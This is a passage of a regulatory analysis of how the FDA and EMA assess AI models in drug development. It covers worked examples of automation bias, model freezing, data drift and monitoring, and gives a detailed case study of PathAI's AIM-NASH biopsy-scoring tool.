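| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI product, and users would probably soon stop trusting a real one that erred in 12 cases out of 40. The percentages therefore don't transfer directly to a clinical trial, but the direction of the effect matters for any company that relies on a human check.

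Suppose Drug A's sponsor has a doctor review all 630 low-risk ratings, three of which are wrong, before anyone goes home. If doctors working alone would recognise four out of five wrongly rated patients, the sponsor might expect fewer than one of the three to be sent home. But if the low-risk rating influences the doctors as strongly as the wrong suggestions influenced the inexperienced radiologists, they will recognise only one in five, and two or three of the patients will still go home.

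Staff can also trust the model too little, which a test of the software alone would not reveal. Only 47 of the 370 patients rated high-risk, about one in eight, had the reaction. Staff who have seen many such patients recover without trouble may begin to overrule the model when beds are short.

A realistic test of the team is difficult to design. Wrong low-risk ratings are so rare in this example that a doctor could review 200 cases and see only one. The sponsor could add more, but the doctors may then become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in practice. Starting with a run of correct ratings, as Dratsch and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. The test should also use the screen that staff will see in the trial, since they may check a percentage more or less carefully than a green "low risk" label.

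### Deciding whether the model is adequate

In step 5, the company carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA. In step 6, it writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any deviations from the plan. Suppose one hospital delivered its laboratory values late, and Drug A's sponsor left 60 of that hospital's patients out of the test. If the hospital treats the sickest patients, the model's results will look better than they should. A reviewer can spot this only if the report mentions the exclusion. The company may have to submit the report or only keep it for inspection, and the FDA wants to discuss which applies during the early consultation.

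Step 7 is the decision itself. If either the company or the FDA concludes that the evidence is too weak for the model's risk, the FDA lists five possible responses:

1. Add other kinds of evidence, so that the decision depends less on the model.
2. Test the model more rigorously, or add more development data.
3. Introduce controls that reduce the risk.
4. Change the modelling approach.
5. Reject the context of use, or revise it.

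For Drug A, the first could be the extra blood test and the third could be a nurse on call, neither of which changes the software. The second might mean collecting data on more people over 75, and the fifth might mean using the model only for younger patients and keeping everyone else in hospital.

If the sponsor takes the last option and narrows the context of use to younger patients, it will be choosing that group after seeing that the model detected 44 of 45 reactions in it. A model tends to do less well the next time it is tested on a group chosen for its good results. Under the EMA's rule on test data, a retrained model would need a fresh test, and the same logic applies to a context of use narrowed in response to the first test. The sponsor can avoid some of this work by deciding before the test what it will do if the model performs poorly in older patients.

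### Fixing the model before the analysis

When a model analyses data in a pivotal trial, one of the late-stage trials on which approval mainly depends, the EMA treats the model as part of the statistical analysis. The sponsor's statistical analysis plan has to specify the model and how the data will be prepared. The sponsor must freeze both, so that no parameter can change, before it locks the trial database and learns which patients received the medicine.

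If a sponsor changes the model or the data processing after opening the trial dataset, without having planned the change, the EMA considers the analysis post hoc, meaning after the fact, and will not accept the results as confirmation that the medicine works. The timing matters because many defensible models can give slightly different answers. Suppose an AI model measures tumours for the main result of a cancer trial, and the medicine shows a statistically significant benefit with one version of the model but narrowly fails to with another. A sponsor that could choose a version after seeing both results would be tempted to pick the favourable one. The EMA also encourages sponsors to publish their models in an open repository before the trial uses them, so that outsiders can examine them.

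For the same reason, the EMA does not accept incremental learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters as new data arrive, in pivotal trials. If the tumour model kept learning, it would measure a patient in the second month differently from an identical patient in the twentieth. A sponsor that wants to modify a model during the trial must return to the regulator to amend the analysis plan.

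The EMA is more flexible about pharmacovigilance, where a model that classifies side-effect reports may keep learning as long as the company validates it, monitors it and documents its performance. The company wants the model to recognise new kinds of reaction, and there is no single final analysis that a changing model could compromise. However, studies that the EU imposes as a condition of approval may have to follow the stricter rules for pivotal trials.

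The FDA's draft does not ban models that keep learning, but it tells companies to expect, identify and evaluate the changes that some models make without human intervention. Its main example is manufacturing, where the EU is adding its own limits. The FDA also notes that companies usually present results from a model at one point in time, in which case continued learning is not an issue.

### When the patients change

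A frozen model can still get worse when the patients or measurements change. The FDA calls this data drift. Suppose the test satisfied Drug A's sponsor and the FDA, and the sponsor now uses the model to decide who goes home. The sponsor also adds several clinics for older people to the trial. Of the next 1,000 patients, 400 are over 75, compared with 100 in the test. The reaction is equally common at all ages, so 50 people still have it, but 20 of them are now over 75.

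The model detects 60% of reactions in older patients, as it did in the test. One plausible reason it misses the rest is that older people often have less muscle. Creatinine comes from muscle, so their levels can look normal even when their kidneys work poorly. If the specificity stays at 66%, the results change as follows.

| | Test patients | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients over 75 | 100 | 400 |
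| Reactions detected, age 75 or under | 44 of 45 | 29 of 30 |
| Reactions detected, over 75 | 3 of 5 | 12 of 20 |
| Missed cases | 3 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 82% |
| Specificity | 66% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 67.4% | 66.8% |
| Chance of a reaction after a low-risk rating | 1 in 210 | 1 in 71 |

The number of missed cases triples even though nobody has changed the software. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, so a sponsor that monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the increase.

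The ninth principle calls for scheduled monitoring but gives no schedule. Suppose the sponsor reviews the results after every 200 patients and investigates whenever the model has missed two or more reactions in that group. With the original mix of patients, about one review in eight would raise a false alarm. With the new mix, each review has a 54% chance of raising the alarm, and there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the first two will. By the second review, the sponsor will probably have sent home three or four people who went on to have the reaction.

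Counting missed cases is slow because the cases are rare, and it detects the problem only after patients have been harmed. The sponsor should therefore also monitor the inputs. Among the first 200 patients, it would find about 80 people over 75, when the test results led it to expect 20. That difference is far too large to be chance, and the sponsor could see it at enrolment, before anyone received the medicine. But many changes in a patient population don't harm a model's performance, so the sponsor should still count missed cases.

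Drug A's sponsor learns within a day whether a rating was right, but in other uses people may never learn the correct answer unless they look for it. The EMA suggests regularly having people classify a sample of cases by hand, or using test sets from an external quality control programme. For the model that sorts side-effect reports, an experienced reviewer might reclassify 100 reports a month without seeing the model's answers.

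### Acting on an alarm

A model must stay frozen during a pivotal trial, so a sponsor that finds drift can't simply retrain it and carry on. The EMA wants every model to have a risk management plan that covers likely failures, what would trigger a suspension, and how to suspend the model. If Drug A's sponsor suspends its model, the safe alternative is to keep all patients in hospital for 24 hours.

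It could also suspend the model only for people over 75. In the example, this would reduce the missed cases from nine to one. About 260 more people would stay overnight, eight of whom would have had the reaction at home. The sponsor would still have to agree the change with the regulators, but that would be much easier if the plan had included the option from the start.

A model may run in a factory for years, so changes to it are routine. If Drug B's manufacturer buys vials from a new supplier, the glass may reflect light differently, and the camera's model may misjudge the fill level. The FDA expects the manufacturer to assess such changes through its existing system for controlling production changes. Depending on the effect, the manufacturer may have to retrain the model, test it again and report the change to the agency.

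The manufacturer should keep a detailed maintenance plan at the factory that lists the performance measures, the monitoring frequency and the events that trigger a new test. If the model is specific to one product or process, the manufacturer should include a summary of the plan in the marketing application. It can also propose there how to handle future changes, including which ones it may make without asking first. This helps when a model needs regular updates, because the manufacturer and the FDA can agree on the limits before production depends on them.

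## What did it take for one AI tool to be accepted by both agencies?

AIM-NASH, the tool that helps pathologists grade liver biopsies, was the first AI tool that either agency qualified for use in drug development. Its developer, the Boston company PathAI, spent almost six years getting it qualified in the United States and about four in the EU. The tool is for trials in MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease with inflammation and often scarring. MASH was called NASH until 2023, and PathAI now sells the tool as AIM-MASH AI Assist.

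When a regulator qualifies a method, it reviews the method separately from any particular medicine and accepts it for a stated context of use. Any company can then use the method for that purpose, as Reuters' *US FDA qualifies first AI tool* (2025) notes. Under section 507 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then a full package of evidence. In a timeline it gave the EMA, PathAI lists a first meeting with the FDA in January 2020, a letter of intent that April and a revised plan in November 2021, after two FDA memoranda on whether earlier versions were ready for review. The last stage can also be slow, as FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), a letter about a different biomarker, is dated almost two years after the agency received the full package.

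PathAI asked the EMA for advice on its development plan in 2021 and submitted its results in June 2023. The agency's committee for human medicines consulted the public for seven weeks and adopted the *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* on 27 February 2025. The EMA announced it on 20 March, which Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* gives as the date of the decision.

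### How disagreement between pathologists hides a drug's effect

A pathologist scores four features of a MASH biopsy: fat (0 to 3); inflammation (0 to 3); ballooning, or swollen and damaged liver cells (0 to 2); and fibrosis, or scarring (0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis). The first three add up to an activity score. Trials typically admit people with an activity score of at least 4 and stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. A second biopsy, often about a year later, shows whether the disease has resolved or the fibrosis has improved by at least one stage.

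Experts often disagree about these scores. The EMA cites a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues in which pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage in only 51% of cases. Other studies found better agreement, and the EMA suspected that this one was close to a worst case.

Suppose, as an invented example, that fibrosis truly improves in 30% of patients on a drug and 15% on a placebo. The pathologist recognises 80% of real improvements but also sees improvement in 20% of the patients who had none. The trial would then report improvement in about 38% of patients on the drug and 29% on the placebo, reducing a true difference of 15 percentage points to 9. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the company would need about 430 patients in each group instead of about 120. Wrong scores at enrolment would weaken the trial further by admitting people whose disease the drug was not meant to treat.

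The usual remedy is for two pathologists to read every biopsy and a third to settle disagreements. This takes time, and the pathologists still have to interpret the same ambiguous cells.

### How the tool scores a biopsy

The EMA describes a process in which software proposes the scores and one pathologist reviews them:

1. A laboratory stains two slices of the biopsy, one to show fat, inflammation and ballooning and the other to show fibrosis. It scans both at 40 times magnification and uploads the images.
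2. One neural network finds artefacts, such as blurred areas. Others classify each pixel, for example as fat or as scar tissue, and produce coloured overlays.
3. A second type of network, which analyses how these features are arranged across the slide, turns the pattern into four scores.
4. The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases and reviews the scores.
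5. If the pathologist's own view is within one point of the software's score, the software's score stands. If they differ by two points or more, a second pathologist reads the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

The fifth step limits what the pathologist can correct. In PathAI's main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. PathAI justifies the two-point rule by saying it keeps individual habits out of the scores. But many trials count a change of one fibrosis stage as success, so the software's score usually stands in the borderline cases that decide the result.

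### What PathAI tested

PathAI trained the pixel networks on more than 6,000 images of each stain from six MASH trials, and added slides from patients with other liver diseases. According to the EMA, 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations, although Reuters reported 59 pathologists when the agency announced its decision. Ten pathologists then scored a subset of the slides to train the scoring networks. These networks also estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, so that the finished tool could exclude that bias from its scores.

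The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials, none of which had supplied training data. The reference standard was a panel of two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties. Eight other pathologists read the slides unaided, at least three per biopsy, and six used the tool. Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues published the validation work in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024).

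The table shows agreement with the panel, measured by weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Small disagreements lower the score less than large ones.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
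| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

PathAI set out to show that assisted reading was at most 0.1 worse than unaided reading. It succeeded for all four features, and assisted reading was clearly better for inflammation and ballooning. That improvement is useful because pathologists disagree most on these two features. There was almost no gain for fat or fibrosis. The small gain for fibrosis matters because fibrosis may be the best predictor of how a patient will fare. A 2015 study by Angulo and colleagues, which the EMA lists among its references, found that fibrosis was the only biopsy feature associated with long-term outcomes.

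The last two columns are nearly identical, so the pathologist's review added little measurable accuracy, except perhaps for fibrosis. The small effect is unsurprising because one-point disagreements don't change the score. The review still has a purpose, because a pathologist can reject a bad slide or notice a different disease.

A separate study tested whether the tool gives the same answer twice. PathAI planned to use 150 biopsies, and the analyses included about 140.

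| Feature | Tool, same scanner on three days | Tool, three sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

The tool was far more consistent than the pathologists. But PathAI had also aimed for agreement significantly above 85%, and across sites the tool reached this only for ballooning. The software gives the same score when it analyses the same image again, and in this sense it is "100% repeatable", as PathAI (2025) calls it in its announcement of the US decision. But a new scan of the same slide can produce a different score, so a trial that sends a patient's first and second biopsies to different laboratories may record a change caused by the scanning. The EMA advises companies to standardise staining and scanning as far as possible.

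Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy, since a tool can repeat the same mistake every time. Comparison with the reference panel can't fully establish the tool's accuracy, because PathAI chose the experts and their own judgments vary. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a paper on the tool's development, reports that the tool's scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis lived without their disease progressing, an outcome that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. However, those scores were continuous, on a finer scale than the whole-number grades that the EMA accepted.

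### Where the tool did worse

The tool performed worst on early fibrosis. Stages 0 to 2 made up only 16% of the fibrosis training slides, and the EMA asked whether the training data included enough of them. PathAI replied that it had given rare categories extra weight in training. In the main study, agreement with the panel on whether a patient had stage 0 or 1 was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it. The confidence interval included a drop in agreement of up to 0.129, more than the 0.1 that PathAI accepted in its main comparison.

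For stages 2 and 3, the group that many trials recruit, pathologists using the tool correctly identified more of the patients who belonged (by 9.3 percentage points) but correctly excluded fewer of those who didn't (by 8.6 points). A company using the tool for enrolment would probably fill its trial faster but enrol more patients at the wrong stage. The EMA could not tell whether the weakness in early fibrosis was systematic or due to chance.

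The coloured overlays formally failed one of their tests. PathAI wanted to show that they marked each feature well enough in more than 85% of image sections. For ballooning the result was 87%, but the confidence interval extended down to 83%. Most of the shortfall came from one of the three reviewing pathologists, who counted certain cells as ballooned when the other two did not. The EMA accepted the result because the overlays only direct the pathologist's attention and don't determine the score.

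A more basic problem was that PathAI had compared its tool with individual pathologists, although in a trial the tool and one pathologist would replace a whole panel. The EMA considered the panel the more relevant benchmark. During the review, PathAI therefore added an analysis that compared assisted reading with the combined scores of several unaided pathologists. Assisted reading did slightly worse, though within the 0.1 margin. PathAI's advertising claim that the tool is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists" depends on this added analysis and on accepting that margin.

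### Scoring finished trials again

PathAI also used the tool, without a pathologist's review, to rescore biopsies from completed trials. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the tool's scores showed a statistically significant benefit that the original reading had not shown. In a trial of semaglutide, they showed a clearer relationship between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses.

The EMA concluded that the tool made results clearer without introducing bias, but one of the agency's examples is less favourable. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the central pathologist found that the activity score improved by at least two points in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo. With the tool, the figures were 41% and 19%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tool's was smaller and had weaker statistical support (p = 0.03 compared with 0.004). Consistent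 scoring doesn't guarantee a more favourable result, and the smaller difference would count in the tool's favour if the pathologist's reading was too generous.

PathAI's *A New Path Forward* makes a bolder claim about WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of a drug combination in patients with cirrhosis. The trial missed its main goal on fibrosis when pathologists read the biopsies, but according to PathAI it would have met that goal with the tool. This is a good reason to plan to use the tool in the next trial, but a post hoc analysis can't make this one a success.

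### What each agency accepted

The FDA announced its decision on 8 December 2025, nine months after the EMA. The FDA (2025) describes the qualified use only briefly, but PathAI adds details in its own statements.

| | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted use | Scoring biopsies for enrolment and for primary or secondary outcomes in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials | Helping pathologists assess disease activity in MASH trials. PathAI specifies phase 2 and 3, enrolment, and endpoints for accelerated approval |
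| Pathologist's role | One central pathologist checks the sample, then accepts or rejects each score | Pathologists review the slide and the scores, and are "fully responsible for final interpretation" |
| Scanner | Aperio AT2 only | Not specified in the announcement |
| Software version | The locked version that the EMA reviewed | Not specified in the announcement |
| Later changes | Companies document all changes, and major ones may need a new qualification | Not specified in the announcement |

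Both agencies accepted the tool only as an aid to a pathologist, not for automatic scoring. The EMA accepted that the tool was superior for inflammation and ballooning, while the FDA wrote only that assisted readings and individual pathologists' readings were "similar" in how they compared with expert consensus. The FDA's wording is more cautious, but similar performance is enough to make the tool useful, because a company benefits if one assisted pathologist can do the work of several.

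It is less clear who is responsible for the final reading. The FDA assigns that responsibility entirely to the pathologist, and the EMA expects the pathologist to "take an active role". Yet under the procedure described in the EMA's opinion, a pathologist who sees stage 2 where the tool gives stage 3 would sign off on stage 3. The EMA leaves it to each trial's protocol to specify how to handle scores from the tool that pathologists reject. It also advises companies to check whether the drug's apparent effect changes when they use the rejected scores instead of the pathologists' own.

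PathAI can't retrain the tool freely, because the EMA's acceptance covers only the locked version. The company has recorded three further versions and classed them all as low-risk changes, and the EMA agreed. But small changes can add up, and the EU has no procedure for updating a qualification. A drug company that uses the tool must therefore describe every change, however minor, in its application to market the medicine. If there have been several major changes, the EMA recommends discussing a new qualification first.

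In the US, according to PathAI, companies can use the tool within its qualified context without resubmitting the evidence or having CDER review it again. This is the main practical benefit of qualification, but it will last only as long as trials depend on biopsies. The FDA has also accepted an initial proposal for a non-invasive measure that could replace biopsies.

### How the case compares with the ten principles

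The EMA adopted its opinion almost eleven months before the joint principles appeared, and the FDA announced its decision five weeks before them. The case illustrates the kind of practice the principles summarise, but it came too early to show their effect.

The fourth principle, on context of use, fits best, because the review narrowed PathAI's claims. PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposed the scores as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for how patients fare. By the time the company applied to the EMA, it was proposing a "monitoring biomarker" to help pathologists. The final EMA text adds the single central pathologist, the steps this person must take and the scanner model, each of which matches something PathAI had tested.

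The eighth principle calls for testing the complete system, and PathAI did this by measuring how well pathologists and the software performed together. It did not separately measure how often pathologists catch the tool's mistakes. When two pathologists used the tool on the same slide, they agreed almost perfectly. This could mean that the tool helped both read the biopsy correctly, or only that both accepted its score.

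There is also good evidence that PathAI followed the development practices in the seventh principle and kept the documentation described in the sixth. It fixed the versions of its development software so that it could reproduce the model's results, and its pathologists reviewed about 10% of each new annotator's early work. However, the EMA describes the pass marks for the first internal test as predefined in its summary, but notes in the detailed section that PathAI had not documented them beforehand.

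Life cycle management, the ninth principle, was the least settled part of the review. PathAI plans to monitor the tool in trials, paying more attention to the rare scores, and to investigate any shift in how often pathologists disagree with it. The EMA supported the plan but found that it did not address how the performance of machine learning models can gradually decline. The agency acknowledged that no established framework existed for this problem. Its own solution was reporting through each medicine's application, which it called a "pragmatic alternative".

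This also illustrates a limit of the third principle, on standards, because a company can follow recognised standards and still leave a risk uncovered. PathAI based its procedure for changes on ISO 13485, a quality standard for medical devices, and on FDA device rules, but the EMA warned that these might not cover the deterioration of AI models.

The case hardly tests the second principle, because the EMA did not formally rate the tool's risk and then scale the evidence to that rating. The case also does not show how much less evidence would be enough for a minor use, because a tool that can determine a trial's main result would clearly have high regulatory impact under the agency's reflection paper.

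This case provides little evidence on the first principle beyond the pathologist's role. The EMA reports accuracy by trial, visit and disease stage, but not by patients' age, sex or ethnicity. It notes that PathAI generated all its validation data in the United States, and recommends including pathologists from other regions in any future study. As for the tenth principle, the EMA planned to publish the user manual, which is written for pathologists. Neither agency's decision addresses what information patients should receive about software used to help decide whether they can join a trial.

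## Are the principles binding, and what applies in the United States?

The joint principles are not binding. A company doesn't break US law by ignoring them, and the FDA can't refuse an application merely because the applicant departed from one. Companies must still follow older laws on medicines, whether or not they use AI.

### From statute to principles

Congress passes statutes, and the FDA adopts regulations under them, normally after publishing a proposal and considering public comments. Both have the force of law. In guidance documents, the FDA explains how it interprets the law or what evidence it would like to see. A company may take a different approach from the guidance if it still complies with the statutes and regulations.

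| Level | Example that matters for AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding |
| Regulation | 21 CFR part 211, on drug manufacturing | Binding |
| Final guidance | ICH M15, on models in drug development | Not binding on companies, but FDA staff need a good reason and a supervisor's agreement to depart from it |
| Draft guidance | The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI | Not binding: a proposal that may change |
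| Joint principles | The ten principles of January 2026 | Not binding: ideas that developers "can consider" |

The FDA does not seem to have issued the principles as guidance. Its list of new CDER guidance has entries for 12 and 21 January 2026 but none for 14 January, when the principles came out. CDER's AI page includes them under "Selected Guidances and Publications", which leaves the question open. If they are not guidance, the rule that restrains staff from departing from guidance doesn't apply to them, so a sponsor that follows all ten can't hold a reviewer to them.

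### How existing duties apply to AI

The principles can still matter because following them helps a company meet binding duties. Suppose Drug A's sponsor asks to start the trial in which a model alone decides who goes home. The FDA's regulations on experimental drugs allow it to place a trial on hold if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk. A reviewer will want to know how often the model misses a reaction, and in which patients. The sponsor will have answers if it defined the context of use and tested the complete system. If it doesn't have them, the FDA may put the trial on hold because of the danger to participants, and would not need to cite the principles to do so.

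The same applies when a company asks to sell a medicine. By statute, the company has to provide substantial evidence that the medicine works. If a model measured the tumours in a cancer trial and the company can't show that the measurements are reliable, the FDA can conclude that the trial does not provide that evidence.

The FDA has already applied binding manufacturing rules to a company's use of AI. It inspected a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan in October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. It had not adequately reviewed these documents, violating a regulation that makes the quality control unit responsible for approving them. The company had also sold its products without first validating the manufacturing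 process, and the owner told the inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned this requirement.

Besides the problems with AI, the inspectors found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company had stopped production by the time the FDA wrote, but the agency still warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction if the company didn't correct the violations.

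In the letter, the FDA cited the statute and the manufacturing regulations, but not the joint principles or its draft guidance on AI. The principles may not have applied, because they cover AI that generates or analyses evidence, and a written procedure for mixing a cream is not clearly evidence. The binding rules covered this use of AI because they apply to the document regardless of how the company produced it.

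The FDA's warning letter also used much firmer language than the principles do. If the company resumes production and uses AI to help meet manufacturing rules, an authorised person in its quality unit "must" review and clear any output or recommendation. Read literally, this would require someone to check every result from the camera that inspects vials of Drug B. The FDA was probably thinking of documents, since its examples are procedures and specifications. Its draft guidance also accepts that staff measure only a sample of the vials. In any case, a warning letter to one company is not a general rule.

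DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reasonably concludes that the FDA does not prohibit AI in drug manufacturing but will not accept it as an excuse for missing controls. The law firm also considers the letter consistent with the draft guidance, under which companies should validate AI for its purpose and keep the evidence in their quality records.

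### The status of the draft guidance

The FDA had not finalised its draft guidance on AI by 20 October 2026, more than 21 months after publishing it. The newest entries on CDER's list carry that date. CBER's list, *Recently Issued Guidance Documents*, runs to August and contains no final AI guidance either. The FDA's web page for the guidance lists it as a draft that is "Not for implementation".

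The public had 90 days to comment, until April 2025. Several of the main comments concerned the risk assessment, including the vague risk matrix and the weight given to human oversight. Summing up the comments at the June 2026 conference, Anindita Saha of the FDA said the agency had heard "loud and clear" that industry wants practical examples and use cases, Eglovitch reported.

Some of the uncertainty goes beyond the draft. In December 2025, speakers at a food and drug law conference asked the FDA to clarify how it will regulate AI that a company uses to develop or make a product but that is not part of the product. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) mentions large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

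The FDA could answer much of this by publishing worked examples, even before it finalises the guidance. In September 2025 it published similar examples of how real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as health records and insurance claims, had supported its decisions, and it added more in June 2026. Confidentiality limits what the agency can say about AI submissions, but it faced a similar constraint with real-world evidence.

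CDER's published plans do not give a date for the final guidance. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) covers new and revised drafts, so a plan to finalise an existing draft would not appear there. In July, CDER added to the agenda a planned supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The supplement was not on the list of issued guidance by 20 October. CDER is free to depart from the agenda, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

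### What a sponsor can do in the meantime

The FDA's draft guidance is the best available indication of what its reviewers will ask, though no company has to follow it. A sponsor can work through the seven steps now and record where it chose another method and why. Most of this work will still be useful if the final version differs, because any version would require the sponsor to know what its model does and how often it fails.

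The most useful step is to talk to the FDA before testing the model. A sponsor can raise AI at the ordinary meetings it holds with the agency about a medicine, for which the FDA issued final guidance in August 2026. For some uses, one of the specialised programmes that Abdoo described in his May speech may suit better:

- the Complex Innovative Trial Design programme, for example for a trial whose design adapts as results arrive
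- the Model-Informed Drug Development programme, for models that help choose a dose
- the Advancing Real-World Evidence programme, for evidence from sources such as health records
- the Emerging Technology Program, for new manufacturing methods

CDER also has a mailbox for questions about AI in drug development. It could help a sponsor that does not know which programme to approach, but it does not replace a meeting about a particular model.

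Drug A's sponsor should make sure the meeting minutes record what the FDA said about the sponsor's context of use, risk rating and proposed limit on missed reactions. The reviewers may have changed by the time the sponsor submits its results. The minutes would not guarantee approval, but the new reviewers could see what their predecessors had considered reasonable.

Sponsors can also still comment on the draft, because the FDA accepts comments on any guidance at any time. A company that found a gap while testing a real model could give the agency the kind of practical example others have asked for.

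### The proposed pilot on early-phase trials

On 29 April 2026 the FDA asked for advice on a pilot programme to study whether AI can speed up early trials and improve the decisions made in them. In its notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), the agency suggests several uses of AI, including recruiting patients, increasing doses and monitoring safety. The pilot would recruit sponsors running or planning early trials.

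Many of the FDA's questions concern how to measure success. For example, it asks how to compare decisions made with AI to those made without it, and whether to use past or current trials as the comparison. This is hard because early trials are small. If a trial with AI finds the right dose two months sooner than an earlier trial of a different drug, the drug in the AI trial might have been easier to study.

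The FDA said that in the pilot it would apply considerations from its draft guidance, even though that document is labeled "Not for implementation". It also said it would follow principles aligned with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that develops technical standards. It did not mention the joint principles, which were only three months old. The NIST list includes accountability and fairness, and the FDA also asks how to assess fairness across demographic and clinical subgroups. The joint principles omit these subjects, so a sponsor in the pilot would need to consult other documents as well.

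The FDA extended the deadline for comments, and almost 240 organisations and individuals responded. Many wanted to know what the pilot was for, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. The agency had announced the pilot together with two studies of "real-time" trials, in which sponsors report results to the FDA while the trial is still running. The trade group BIO could not tell whether the pilot's main aim was to develop real-time reporting or to promote AI. These are separate aims, because a sponsor can do either one without the other.

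BIO also asked whether sponsors should disclose their use of AI in trial protocols and consent forms, and whether an AI dose recommendation would require changing the protocol. These questions would matter outside the pilot too. The tenth joint principle calls for clear information for patients, but the agencies don't say which document should contain it.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which regulatory gap the FDA wanted to close, and considered the pilot's proposed length of three to six months too short to get the information the agency wanted. The criticism of the length is convincing, because one of the FDA's questions is how to measure whether better early decisions reduce failures in late-stage trials, which may come years later. A short pilot could still produce useful examples of how sponsors and reviewers agree on a context of use. Abdoo described it in May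 as a proposed summer pilot, but Al-Faruque was still reporting requests for basic clarification on 1 July.

### New leadership at the FDA

Commissioner Marty Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, two weeks after the FDA published the pilot notice. Other senior officials left too, including Jeremy Walsh, the agency's first chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, its acting chief information officer. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been deputy commissioner for food, became acting commissioner.

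Makary had announced many policies in press releases, articles and podcasts instead of using the formal process. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, argues that such policies are easier for a successor to reverse and less likely to survive a court challenge. PharmaVoice reported in July that Diamantas had since confirmed that Makary's informal statements are not official policy.

The draft guidance is less vulnerable to a change of commissioner, because the FDA issued it formally in January 2025, before Makary took office, and asked for public comment. The joint principles have less procedural protection, and a new commissioner could stop using them without changing any rule. Dropping them would not release companies from any duty, since the principles create none, and the EMA could continue to use them.

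Diamantas says AI remains a top priority for the FDA, but this could refer to guidance for companies or to software for the agency's own staff. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy who now works at the research contractor Parexel, told PharmaVoice that the agency's policies on sponsors' use of AI had not changed and that she did not expect them to. CDER's structure may help explain this continuity. A CDER AI Council has coordinated policy on AI in regulatory decisions since 2024, so the work did not depend entirely on the commissioner's office.

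The pilot is more vulnerable, because an official in the commissioner's office was supposed to coordinate it. Turow expects the related real-time trial initiative to continue in some form but does not know who will lead it. Turow advises companies to treat the current material as indicative only. A sponsor should not design a trial around either programme until the FDA publishes firm terms.

One of Makary's informal policies could affect AI indirectly. In February 2026 he announced that one pivotal trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. In June, after he had left, the FDA issued draft guidance on the broader subject of how to demonstrate a medicine's effectiveness, so companies can now comment on that subject through the formal process. If a single trial becomes the norm, approval will depend more on any model that measures the trial's main result, because there will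 be no second trial to expose a mistake.

A return to formal procedures makes policy more stable but slower. Fakhouri estimates that even the fastest guidance would take about a year, which she calls very slow for AI. The draft guidance on AI has already taken much longer.

### The FDA's own use of AI

The departures mainly affect how the FDA uses AI in its own work. In May 2025 the agency gave staff Elsa, a tool based on a large language model, and the FDA says more than 70% of them had used it by December. Staff can use Elsa to summarise public comments or trace the history of a medicine's submissions, which may go back years. Elsa draws on a defined collection of trusted documents to reduce invented answers. In December the agency added AI agents for more complex tasks, including support for reviews and inspections.

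Fakhouri does not believe the FDA uses Elsa to make final decisions, but AI can still influence them. For example, if a summary leaves out one of Drug A's missed reactions, the reviewer may not ask about it. The FDA also uses AI to help choose low-risk factories for one-day inspections, and Turow notes that the agency has said little about how this works. If the software wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, its inspection might be too short.

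The joint principles do not clearly cover the FDA's own uses of AI. A reviewer's use of AI to analyse trial data arguably fits the definition in the text, but the FDA addresses the principles to industry and product developers. The agency's AI web page also has separate sections on supporting innovation by others and on its own work.

The trade group PhRMA wants the FDA to meet the same expectations as the companies it regulates. In its comments on the pilot, it asked the agency to document the credibility of its own AI tools, control changes to them and have a person review their output before it influences a decision. The request is fair because a reviewer's tool can cause a wrong approval or refusal, just as a company's model can. The FDA could state which tasks it gives to AI and how staff check the results without publishing every technical detail.

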